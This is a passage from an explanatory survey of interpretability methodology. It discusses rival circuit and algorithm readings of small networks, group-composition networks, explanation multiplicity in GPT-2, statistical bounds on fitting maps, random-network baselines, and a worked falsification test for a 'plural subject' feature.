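Readings 1 and 4 give a and b opposite roles, but both fit because they use different cutoffs. Each of these neurons is most active on the input 00, less active on 01 and 10, and least active on 11. A low cutoff makes the neuron a NAND gate and a high cutoff makes it a NOR gate, as with the three voltage ranges of Papayannopoulos and colleagues. In more detail, each neuron's activation falls as the number of 1s in the input rises. As accounts of what activates a and b, the two readings are coarse versions of this description. They can still conflict as accounts of which difference in activation matters to the next layer.

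The first three readings differ on what the output depends on. Reading 1 implies that the output does not depend on d, while reading 3 implies that it is copied from d. All three predict the same output on every ordinary input, but interchange interventions would distinguish them.

| Reading | Output for 01 after copying d from 11 | Output for 00 after copying d from 01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
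| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

At most one of the three can predict both results correctly. The consistency criterion doesn't include such interventions, so a further experiment could probably eliminate many of the 45,543 readings. The 159 mappings have already passed this kind of test, so they are stronger evidence that several explanations can survive it.

Each of the 85 circuits can do the task by itself, and a network can contain several such circuits without contradiction. Some may differ only by a connection that has no effect. The circuits conflict if researchers claim that each is the part the intact network relies on. Similarly, two placements of one variable conflict only if researchers claim that each is the only one.

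### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more explanations. They had expected that a larger network might have fewer, because a small part of it could perform the computation while the rest stayed inactive. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. The circuit figures are lower bounds, since the search skipped the largest circuits.

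Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left fewer spare neurons. The decrease was significant up to four gates but not beyond. Adding noise to the training inputs nearly halved the average number of circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the number of readings per circuit from about 2,270 to 16,400. The number of algorithms that fitted hardly changed.

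They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using images from the MNIST collection. It had two layers of 128 neurons, then three layers of three neurons and a single output neuron. They searched only the narrow part, from the first three-neuron layer to the output, and found 3,209 working circuits in it. Attaching any of these to the unchanged earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network. Having many working circuits is therefore not limited to networks trained on logic gates. But the part they searched was about as small as the XOR networks, and they counted only circuits, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many algorithms would fit a wide layer.

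### Choosing a level of description

Whether two interpretations are the same depends on how much detail we count. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. It shows that this definition gives pathological results unless we fix the level of description in advance.

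We can always describe a network as a single step from input to output, and every network with the same outputs implements that description. If any level of description is acceptable, two interpretations are equivalent whenever their outputs are equal, so all the readings of the XOR network count as one interpretation. At the other extreme, a description that includes every weight fits only one network, so no two networks could share an interpretation. We can usefully count the algorithms a network runs only at a level of description between these extremes.

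Sun and Toneva also developed a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without knowing what that interpretation is. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task. They then check whether a network's hidden layers are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The score is 1 if this happens half the time, which means the two networks are indistinguishable, and 0 if it always happens.

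The score was tested on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. There were 100 networks for each of six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count. Networks with the same algorithm scored high with each other. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 with each other on average, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. The score therefore reflects the level of description, since two sorting algorithms are alike if we ignore how they sort.

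Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, the task with Anna, Ben and the pear. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. But Sun and Toneva used those same studies to decide which parts of each model they could safely change, so their test isn't independent of them. The test also measures similarity after a linear conversion, so it would miss an algorithm that two networks store in different non-linear codes.

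### Two readings of a network that combines shuffles

The best-known disagreement over algorithms is about networks trained to combine two shuffles of a set of objects into one. The shuffles of n objects form a group, written Sₙ, because any two can be combined and any one can be undone. The main test case, S₅, has 120 shuffles and therefore 14,400 ordered pairs. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends on the first shuffle to one that depends on the second, then applies ReLU. The output layer uses the results to score every possible answer.

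Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks multiply matrices. Three cards are enough to illustrate the idea. If we place them at the corners of a triangle, each of the six shuffles is a rotation or reflection, and a 2 × 2 matrix describes it. Such a set of matrices is a representation of the group. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for the two shuffles.
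2. Multiply them to get the matrix for the combined shuffle.
3. Multiply the result by the inverse of each candidate's matrix and add up the diagonal entries (the trace).

For the correct candidate, the last multiplication gives the identity matrix, whose trace is 2. Candidates that differ from it by a swap of two cards score 0, and those that differ by a rotation score −1.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same design on the same task but came to a different conclusion. They interpret a neuron as checking one fact about the combined shuffle, such as whether card 1 ends up in position 3. The number for the first shuffle depends only on where it sends card 1, and the number for the second depends only on which position's card it moves to position 3. The table shows a three-card version of their example, with values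 taken before ReLU.

| Position of card 1 after the first shuffle | Second shuffle moves position 1 to 3 | Moves position 2 to 3 | Moves position 3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (value 2) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 2 (value 0) | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| 3 (value −2) | −2 − 2 = −4 | −2 + 0 = −2 | −2 + 2 = 0 |

The sum is 0 exactly when card 1 ends up in position 3. After ReLU, an active neuron is therefore evidence that it doesn't. Each active neuron counts against all the candidates that put its card in its position. The shuffles that send card 1 to a particular position form a coset, one of the equal-sized sets into which a subgroup divides the group. (The subgroup here consists of the shuffles that leave card 1 in place.)

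### The evidence for each reading

Both groups' evidence looked strong. In their main S₅ network, Chughtai and colleagues found that traces from two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the output scores. One is four-dimensional, and the other records only whether a shuffle is odd or even. Removing the directions that encoded the four-dimensional matrix of the combined shuffle raised the network's error from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Replacing the relevant neurons with exact matrix entries lowered the error by 70 per cent.

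Stander and colleagues found that more than 99 per cent of neurons, across 128 networks for S₅ and 100 for S₆, varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall. Most were almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons without this property left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the S₅ networks. They could find no matrix multiplication, except of the single numbers that record whether a permutation is odd or even. They also showed that counting shared cosets produces scores that correlate with the traces, so the main evidence that the networks multiply matrices would also appear if they used cosets instead.

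Stander and colleagues then tested the coset reading by intervening on the network. On that reading, reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution to every neuron should stop the sums from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0 when they did this. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when they reversed both signs, which should do no harm. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should make each neuron a better detector, and the error fell further. They argued that the matrix reading doesn't predict this drop in error.

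Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. (This is a different Wu from the one who replied to Makelov and colleagues.) Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups with useful cosets, so the coset reading can't be right for these networks. Every intervention still changed performance in the same direction as before. Reversing one sign reduced accuracy to 0, reversing both left it at 99.7 per cent, and taking the absolute value reduced the error from 0.071 to 0.0045. The interventions could have refuted the coset reading, but the expected results were only weak evidence for it.

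### Corners of a triangle

Wu and colleagues found a structure in the weights that connects the two readings. In the three-card case, the triangle can be turned so that its corners are at heights 2, 0 and −2, the values in the table above. A neuron compares the height of the corner that a card reaches after the first shuffle with the height of the corner from which the second shuffle fills a position. The heights are constant on cosets because they depend only on where one card goes. They also come from the representation, because its matrices move the corners around.

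With three cards there are nine such neurons, one for each card and final position. No active neuron counts against the correct shuffle, since each card's two heights are equal. For each of the other five shuffles, the activations that count against it add up to 2 or 4. For S₅, the corresponding shape has five corners in four dimensions and needs 25 neurons.

This also explains why, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed, networks learned one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same size. The rarer one needs at least ten vectors instead of the five corners, and therefore 100 neurons.

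Wu and colleagues prove that a single set of weights has the new structure exactly when both earlier observations hold, meaning that the weights are constant on cosets and built from the entries of one representation. The disagreement is about how the neurons combine. A trace gives the same score to all three candidates one swap away from the correct answer, whereas the tilted triangle penalises one of them twice as much as each of the others. Averaging over triangles turned in every direction would make the penalties follow the trace. The matrix reading is therefore an idealised version of the new reading's final step, and the coset reading is a correct but partial description of the neurons.

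### Proving that a reading is enough

Wu and colleagues tested each reading by calculating how much accuracy it could guarantee for a network. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the reading exactly and calculates the margin by which its correct answers outscore the alternatives. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If this maximum difference is smaller than the margin for a pair of shuffles, the real network must get that pair right. A wrong reading can't produce a false guarantee, because the program checks the reading against the real network's weights.

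Running the network on every pair would give the exact accuracy, so a reading helps only if it saves computation. The new reading does, because its idealised network treats every pair alike, so one run is enough to find the margin.

| Method, over 100 S₅ networks | Average guaranteed accuracy (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100 | 2.20 |
| Triangle reading | 50.4 | 0.75 |
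| Coset reading | 0 | not reported |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks and 0 for roughly half. Many of the networks where it failed didn't have the proposed structure. In some, different neurons measured height along different directions, and others lacked some pairs of corners. Yet all 100 networks showed the patterns that the two earlier papers had reported, so those patterns are compatible with an algorithm that nobody has yet worked out.

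The coset reading scores 0 because it leaves many weights unspecified and the program has to assume the worst case for them, so the score doesn't refute the reading. Wu and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix reading either, because it doesn't explain how ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) widened the coset reading by proposing that networks for modular addition use approximate cosets, which can exist even where exact ones don't. If so, Wu and colleagues' networks for addition modulo 53 are no longer a clear example of networks without cosets. The wider reading covers more networks but is a weaker claim about each one. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*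 (2026) returns to the mathematics of representations and extends the analysis to all finite groups.

### Different settings, different circuits

Chughtai's and Stander's groups chose to measure different things, but researchers can also reach different conclusions with the same tool. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched GPT-2 small for the circuit behind indirect object identification, using 15,840 combinations of settings. Mahale used options from published software to vary the search method, the way of disabling a component, the measure of performance and four other choices. Only 7,561 of the combinations produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold.

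A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its main location in the model and its size. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, given by 41.1 per cent of combinations, was that the behaviour depends on a large circuit in the early layers. The next, at 28.5 per cent, was that it depends on a small circuit in the late layers. Fixing the performance measure, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4 per cent.

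Much of this comes from differences in the circuits' size. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. A small circuit could lie entirely inside a large one and still get a different statement. The size differences also weaken Mahale's finding that the median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections, because a circuit of 10 connections inside one of 10,000 would share just 0.1 per cent.

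When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1 per cent. Random circuits disagreed 38.2 per cent of the time under the same conditions, so the searches did not just return random circuits. But agreement between circuits of the same size on which examples they got right was barely above chance, so they are not just different routes to the same behaviour. Mahale has tested only one model and one task, and half of the surviving circuits came from a single measure of performance.

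### Living with several explanations

One response is that explanations don't have to be unique. On the pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss without fully endorsing, an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control a system. Their example is classical mechanics, where Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Different explanations may also suit different purposes, much as Egan says of labels.

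The comparison with mechanics works for value swaps and for readings that differ only in detail, but not for the three readings of the XOR circuit, which predict different results when someone copies the activation of d. If the standard includes control, at most one of those readings can meet it. The pragmatic view therefore permits fewer readings than it first appears to, provided that researchers carry out the interventions on which the readings disagree.

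Mahale objects that some uses of explanations require agreement. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic. An audit is useful because a second auditor should reach the same conclusion, and a filing that names the early layers is of little use if an equally competent analyst would have named the late ones. Mahale proposes accepting such a statement only if most of the defensible settings lead to it. Even the loosest version of the rule requires 80 per cent of those settings to agree, about twice the share that led to the most common statement for GPT-2.

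This rule would make filings more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, since all the settings could share a mistake. It also doesn't help when the analysts agree on the data. All the networks Wu and colleagues studied had both the coset pattern and the representation pattern, and neither pattern guaranteed that a network would answer correctly.

Researchers could also choose the simplest explanation, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that this can settle the matter, because it would mean rejecting a completely different algorithm for having one extra node. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. For the XOR circuits, a researcher would have to show that the remaining neurons can compute XOR on their own and explain why the deleted ones make no difference when the network is intact.

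## When a reading can no longer be refuted

An experiment can fail to rule out either of two readings of a network for different reasons. The readings may differ only in wording, in which case no experiment could separate them and there may be nothing to decide. Or the experiment may have been too weak to reject either one, which researchers can correct by improving their method.

Weak experiments tend to have one of four faults. The table illustrates them with the keys feature, which is high on "the keys" and low on "the key", and makes "are" more likely as the next word. Here, a map is any rule that converts activations into the values of a label, such as "plural" and "not plural".

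| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher picks the map after seeing the results, and it may be as complex as needed | trying layers, directions and cutoffs until one fits "plural subject" | fix the map, then test it on new data |
| Exceptions absorb the failures | "plural subject, except for *lens*" | treat the exception as part of a new label and test that label on new nouns |
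| Only favourable inputs count | scoring the label on the passages that activate the feature most | add random inputs and inputs likely to cause failures |
| The label predicts nothing beyond the data used to find it | "active on these 50 passages" | derive a prediction about other inputs or about effects |

### Counting the maps

We can calculate how much freedom to choose a map is too much. Suppose a researcher can choose among 2^k maps and compares their predictions with n yes-or-no outcomes. To see how easily a map could fit by luck, suppose the outcomes are really n tosses of a fair coin. Each map predicts one particular sequence of results, so it gets them all right with probability 2^(−n). The chance that at least one map succeeds can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is

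2^k × 2^(−n) = 2^(k−n)

With k = 20, there are 1,048,576 maps. If n = 30, the bound is 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024, so a perfect fit is good evidence that the outcomes aren't random. If n = 15, the bound is 2^5 = 32, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Fifteen outcomes can form only 32,768 sequences, so there are on average 32 maps per sequence. If the maps cover every sequence, at least one will fit whatever happens.

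Fresh data gives a stronger test because the researcher chose the map before seeing the data. Suppose a map fits the first 15 outcomes and the researcher tests only that map on 10 new ones. No bits of choice remain (k = 0), so the chance that the map fits all 10 by luck is 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024, however many maps the researcher tried earlier. With 20 bits of choice, it would take 30 outcomes to get the same bound. But if the researcher tries 100 maps on the same 10 new outcomes, the bound on the chance that at least one fits by luck rises to 100 in 1,024, or about 10 per cent.

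Tolerating failures also weakens the evidence quickly, because each map then fits more sequences. The next table keeps k = 20 and n = 30.

| Failures allowed | Sequences that each map fits | Bound on the chance of a lucky fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 31 | 3% |
| 2 | 466 | 46% |
| 3 | 4,526 | no limit |

Real alignment maps have far more freedom than this. A rotation of the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small has 294,528 adjustable angles. At 16 bits per angle, k is about 4.7 million, which is much larger than the number of swaps in a typical experiment. Counting therefore can't rule out luck when a rotation fits the data used to train it, so the evidence has to come from new data. The bound is only an upper limit, so this doesn't show that a rotation can fit anything.

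### When an exception is worth adding

An exception added to a reading may only excuse its failure, or it may be a real discovery. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use ideas from the philosophy of science to tell good explanations from bad ones. They require an explanation to be falsifiable, and beyond that they give most weight to whether it is simple, hard to vary and fruitful. A fruitful explanation predicts data that nobody had when it was proposed.

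The phrase "hard to vary" and the following example come from the physicist David Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes when the goddess Demeter misses her daughter Persephone, who is visiting Hades. The myth is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and the seasons in Australia refute it. But someone could replace Demeter with another goddess without changing any prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, because each detail of that explanation helps account for the seasons. Labels can also contain details that add no predictions. For example, calling the keys feature "the model's concern for plural subjects" predicts nothing that calling it "plural subject" doesn't.

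Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation E as hard to vary if no small edit raises

log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and k(E) measures its complexity. If we use base-2 logarithms and measure complexity in bits, this gives a price for exceptions. Suppose "plural subject" makes each prediction with 95 per cent confidence and fails on one of 30 nouns. Correcting that failure multiplies the probability of the data by 0.95/0.05 = 19, a gain of about 4.2 bits. An exception has to specify which of the 30 nouns it covers, which takes log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. The exception costs more than it gains, so the researcher should keep the simpler label and record an error.

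If "except in Serbian Cyrillic" corrected six failures, it would gain about 25 bits, so it would be worth adding if stating it took fewer bits than that. The result depends on the language used for the description, since a researcher who coined a single word for "plural or *lens*" could make that exception seem to add no length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that interpretability still has no settled measure of simplicity.

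They also offer a measure that doesn't depend on length, adapted from the philosopher Samuel Schindler. If an exception H is added to an explanation E to accommodate awkward data, the measure is P(H) − P(H | E, B), where B is background knowledge. The exception is ad hoc if E and B together make it less likely. By this measure, the exception for Cyrillic does fairly well, because features plausibly work less reliably on text that was rare in training. The exception for "lens" does worse, because nothing about grammatical number suggests it.

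### When rival labels never disagree

If two labels always coincide in a data source, more data from that source can't show which one is right. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, and a neuron that makes it choose the masculine *el*. In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so the labels "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well. The model is making a biased assumption if the neuron responds to the profession, but not if it responds to a stated gender. Testing the model on sentences about female doctors and male nurses would show which one the neuron responds to.

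Sometimes a wrong reading survives because nobody has run the intervention that would refute it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The network still works if someone fixes A or B, but not both, at 0. So a circuit containing only A, one containing only B and one containing both all reproduce its behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help to choose between A and B, because they are interchangeable. But if X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the output changes to 1. This rules out the circuit with only B, and setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes.

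The paper proves that if some explanation is correct on every question, adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that are. Agreement on every test so far is therefore weak evidence that two labels would agree on every possible test. A translation between the labels that preserves all their predictions, including those about interventions, is a better argument. Such a translation exists when values are swapped with matching changes elsewhere, and when the same neuron is labelled "distance" or "distance squared". Researchers can then use whichever label is more convenient.

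Other pairs of labels, such as "true" and "what an educated person would say", make different claims, but on some questions nobody can currently tell them apart. The researcher should report both labels until someone finds a test that distinguishes them.

### From saliency maps to a dead salmon

Researchers were asking for tests that can fail before most of the methods discussed so far existed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and attractive pictures. One of their examples was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues had found that many saliency methods gave nearly the same maps after they randomised all the network's weights. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, which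 doesn't use the network at all, and they looked convincing because people also find edges important.

Leavitt and Morcos showed how to strengthen a hypothesis in stages, using neurons that respond selectively to some feature of the input:

- Very weak: such neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function. No result could refute this, because "foundation" is too vague.
- Weak: if selectivity is important, such neurons should exist. This could be false, but finding a few of them would show little.
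- Average: if selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, disabling such neurons should reduce accuracy.
- Strong: disabling neurons selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on directions spread across neurons, deleting a direction for curves should do more damage.

The strong version includes a rival hypothesis and a result that would favour it. Leavitt and Morcos had also tested a related assumption by training networks with a penalty on neurons selective for particular image classes. The networks largely worked without such neurons, and some performed better.

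Interventions have since become routine, but they haven't solved the problem. Lee and colleagues complain that many proposed features affect several behaviours at once, work on some inputs but not on similar ones, and compete with other features that seem to have the same effect. They think a falsifiable claim needs a stable unit, a predictable effect and clear criteria for success.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from December 2025, concentrates on the missing baseline. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because nobody had corrected for the large number of comparisons. The paper proposes running an interpretability method on B networks that lack the computation in question, and then calculating

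p = (1 + number of these networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If the real network resembled the comparison networks, a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5 per cent of the time. With B comparison networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100.

The paper applies the test to linear probes, with 100 random networks in each experiment. In BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers may still contain the information, since random networks also preserve the identity of the words. The comparison with random networks measures what training adds to the information already available from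 the words.

A third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. In Pythia 160M, the word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. After the vectors had passed through layers with random weights, the figure fell to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. Much of what the probes could predict was therefore already in the word vectors, though the trained layers improved on it.

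Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could fit arbitrary labels, while randomising only the layers tests whether the trained layers add anything to the word vectors. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes baselines that keep the trained network and randomise part of the sparse autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues froze some of an autoencoder's weights at their random starting values or kept them close to those values. Descriptions of the restricted autoencoder's features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one, and on one editing task it scored 0.73 against 0.72. Makelov and colleagues found that a frozen decoder did much worse on another task, which required control of the names in a sentence. High scores for feature descriptions or on the first editing task are therefore poor evidence that training found the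 right directions, but the names task does detect something that training contributed.

A comparison with a random network can also fail to reveal a shortcut in the data. In a study of chess models that Shi and colleagues review, features from an early layer seemed to reconstruct the board with a score of 0.52. When the researchers ignored pieces still on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01.

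### Six levels of claim

Researchers can also protect a claim from refutation by weakening it after they see the results. Someone who set out to show that a model uses a feature might instead report that the model "represents" it. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, which makes this kind of change easier to notice. The table applies these levels to the label "plural subject".

| Level | Claim | Possible evidence |
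|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | the activations carry some information about number | a probe predicts number better than it could without the activations |
| 2. Accessibility | a stated type of probe can read number accurately | a linear probe is accurate on new sentences |
| 3. Identification | the researcher has found the model's own direction for number | the method recovers known directions under the same conditions |
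| 4. Functional substitution | a reconstruction can replace the activations | the model still chooses the right verbs |
| 5. Causal deployment | the feature affects behaviour by the claimed route | changing it switches "is" to "are" by that route |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | the explanation predicts interventions it wasn't fitted to | it correctly predicts the effects on later layers and on the output |

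Reaching one level doesn't guarantee the ones below it. A researcher can control a verb's form without having found the direction the model itself uses for grammatical number. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the right directions have been found either. In an artificial dataset built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, two types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variation but closely matched only three of the directions.

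The size of a component is also not a reliable measure of how much it matters. In another study covered by the survey, a component that accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the vectors for various concepts had most of the effect on a model's answers. Swapping this component between two concepts brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping everything else.

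*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, sets a standard close to the sixth level. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate values match the network's at each layer, which rules out explanations that only imitate the outputs. But a researcher still has to choose how to compare the explanation's values with the activations, and allowing any comparison would bring back the problem of too many maps.

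Stating the level in advance is more useful with a numerical pass mark. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, argues that when a claim misses such a mark, it has failed in a specific way, so researchers can't quietly replace it with a weaker one. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, puts this into practice. Before they had the relevant data, the researchers recorded their predictions, the pass marks, and the results that would count as refutations. Of the seven refutation conditions that applied, two were met. If predictions couldn't be scored because an instrument or intervention had failed its own checks, the researchers put them in a separate category and didn't count them as passes or failures.

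### A test for the keys feature

The following test compares the readings "plural subject" and "noun ending in s". The researcher collects 200 ordinary plurals, such as "keys", and their singulars. They subtract the average activation of the singulars from that of the plurals at one middle layer, and use the result as the feature's direction. The cutoff between high and low is halfway between the two averages. This direction might combine grammatical number and spelling, since both differ between the two groups.

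Before looking at any other nouns, the researcher publishes the layer, direction, cutoff, test sentences, pass marks and level of the claim. The test concerns whether number or spelling can be read along this direction and whether the direction affects the verb, so it addresses levels 2 and 5.

The test nouns are 20 plurals that don't end in *s*, such as "children", "mice" and "police", and 20 singulars that do, such as "lens", "bus" and "virus". The label "plural subject" predicts that the feature will be high on the plurals and low on the singulars, while "noun ending in *s*" predicts the reverse. A label passes if at least 32 of its 40 predictions are correct. If the results were coin tosses, a given label would pass about once in 11,000 attempts, and one of the two would pass about once in 5,500.

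The researcher performs an interchange intervention on the feature in another 40 cases, each time checking whether the model then assigns a higher probability to "is" or "are".

| Base | Source of the new value | "Plural subject" predicts | "Noun ending in s" predicts | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child | The children | are | is | 20 |
| The child | The lens | is | are | 20 |
| The key | The keys | are | are | control |

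The control shows whether the feature can change the verb at all. If it can't, the researcher records the intervention as unscoreable, and the result supports neither label as an account of what the model uses. If it can, the pass mark is again 32 out of 40.

For the random-network baseline, the researcher makes 100 copies of the model that keep the trained word vectors but have random weights in the layers. The researcher then finds a direction in each copy by the same method and scores it on the same 40 nouns. If the real model scores higher than every copy, p = 1/101, or about 0.0099. If several copies do just as well, the label may still describe the direction, but there is no evidence that the layers contributed to it. The random copies can't be expected to choose verbs, so the intervention needs a different comparison, such as 100 random directions in the trained model.

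These rules can reject either label. "Plural subject" fails if the feature is low on "children" and high on "lens", or if the value from "lens" makes the model write "The child are". "Noun ending in s" fails if the feature is high on "children" and low on "lens", or if the value from "children" produces "are". Both labels fail if each gets about 20 predictions right in either part, which might happen if the direction combines number and spelling. The researcher can then propose a third label but has to test it on new nouns.

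*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, recommends that researchers state their assumptions, test at least one of the important ones, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. This test assumes, for example, that the two groups of nouns don't differ in another relevant way. Many irregular plurals are common words for people and animals, so the researcher could repeat the analysis on nouns matched for frequency and topic. If "plural subject" passed only on the unmatched nouns, the result would no longer favour number over frequency or topic as the explanation.

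Even if the reading "plural subject" passes every test, the feature might respond to any plural noun, including the object in "She saw the children". It might track whether "are" is the correct verb. Only a subject such as "you", which takes "are" even when it refers to one person, would reveal this. Or it might track whether there is more than one thing, in which case its activation should be low on "the scissors" when the text describes a single pair. The swap could also work through a parasite feature, and the model might contain a second copy of the same information elsewhere. The result also would not show that the model uses this exact direction for number, because the tests do not compare it with nearby directions that might pass equally well.
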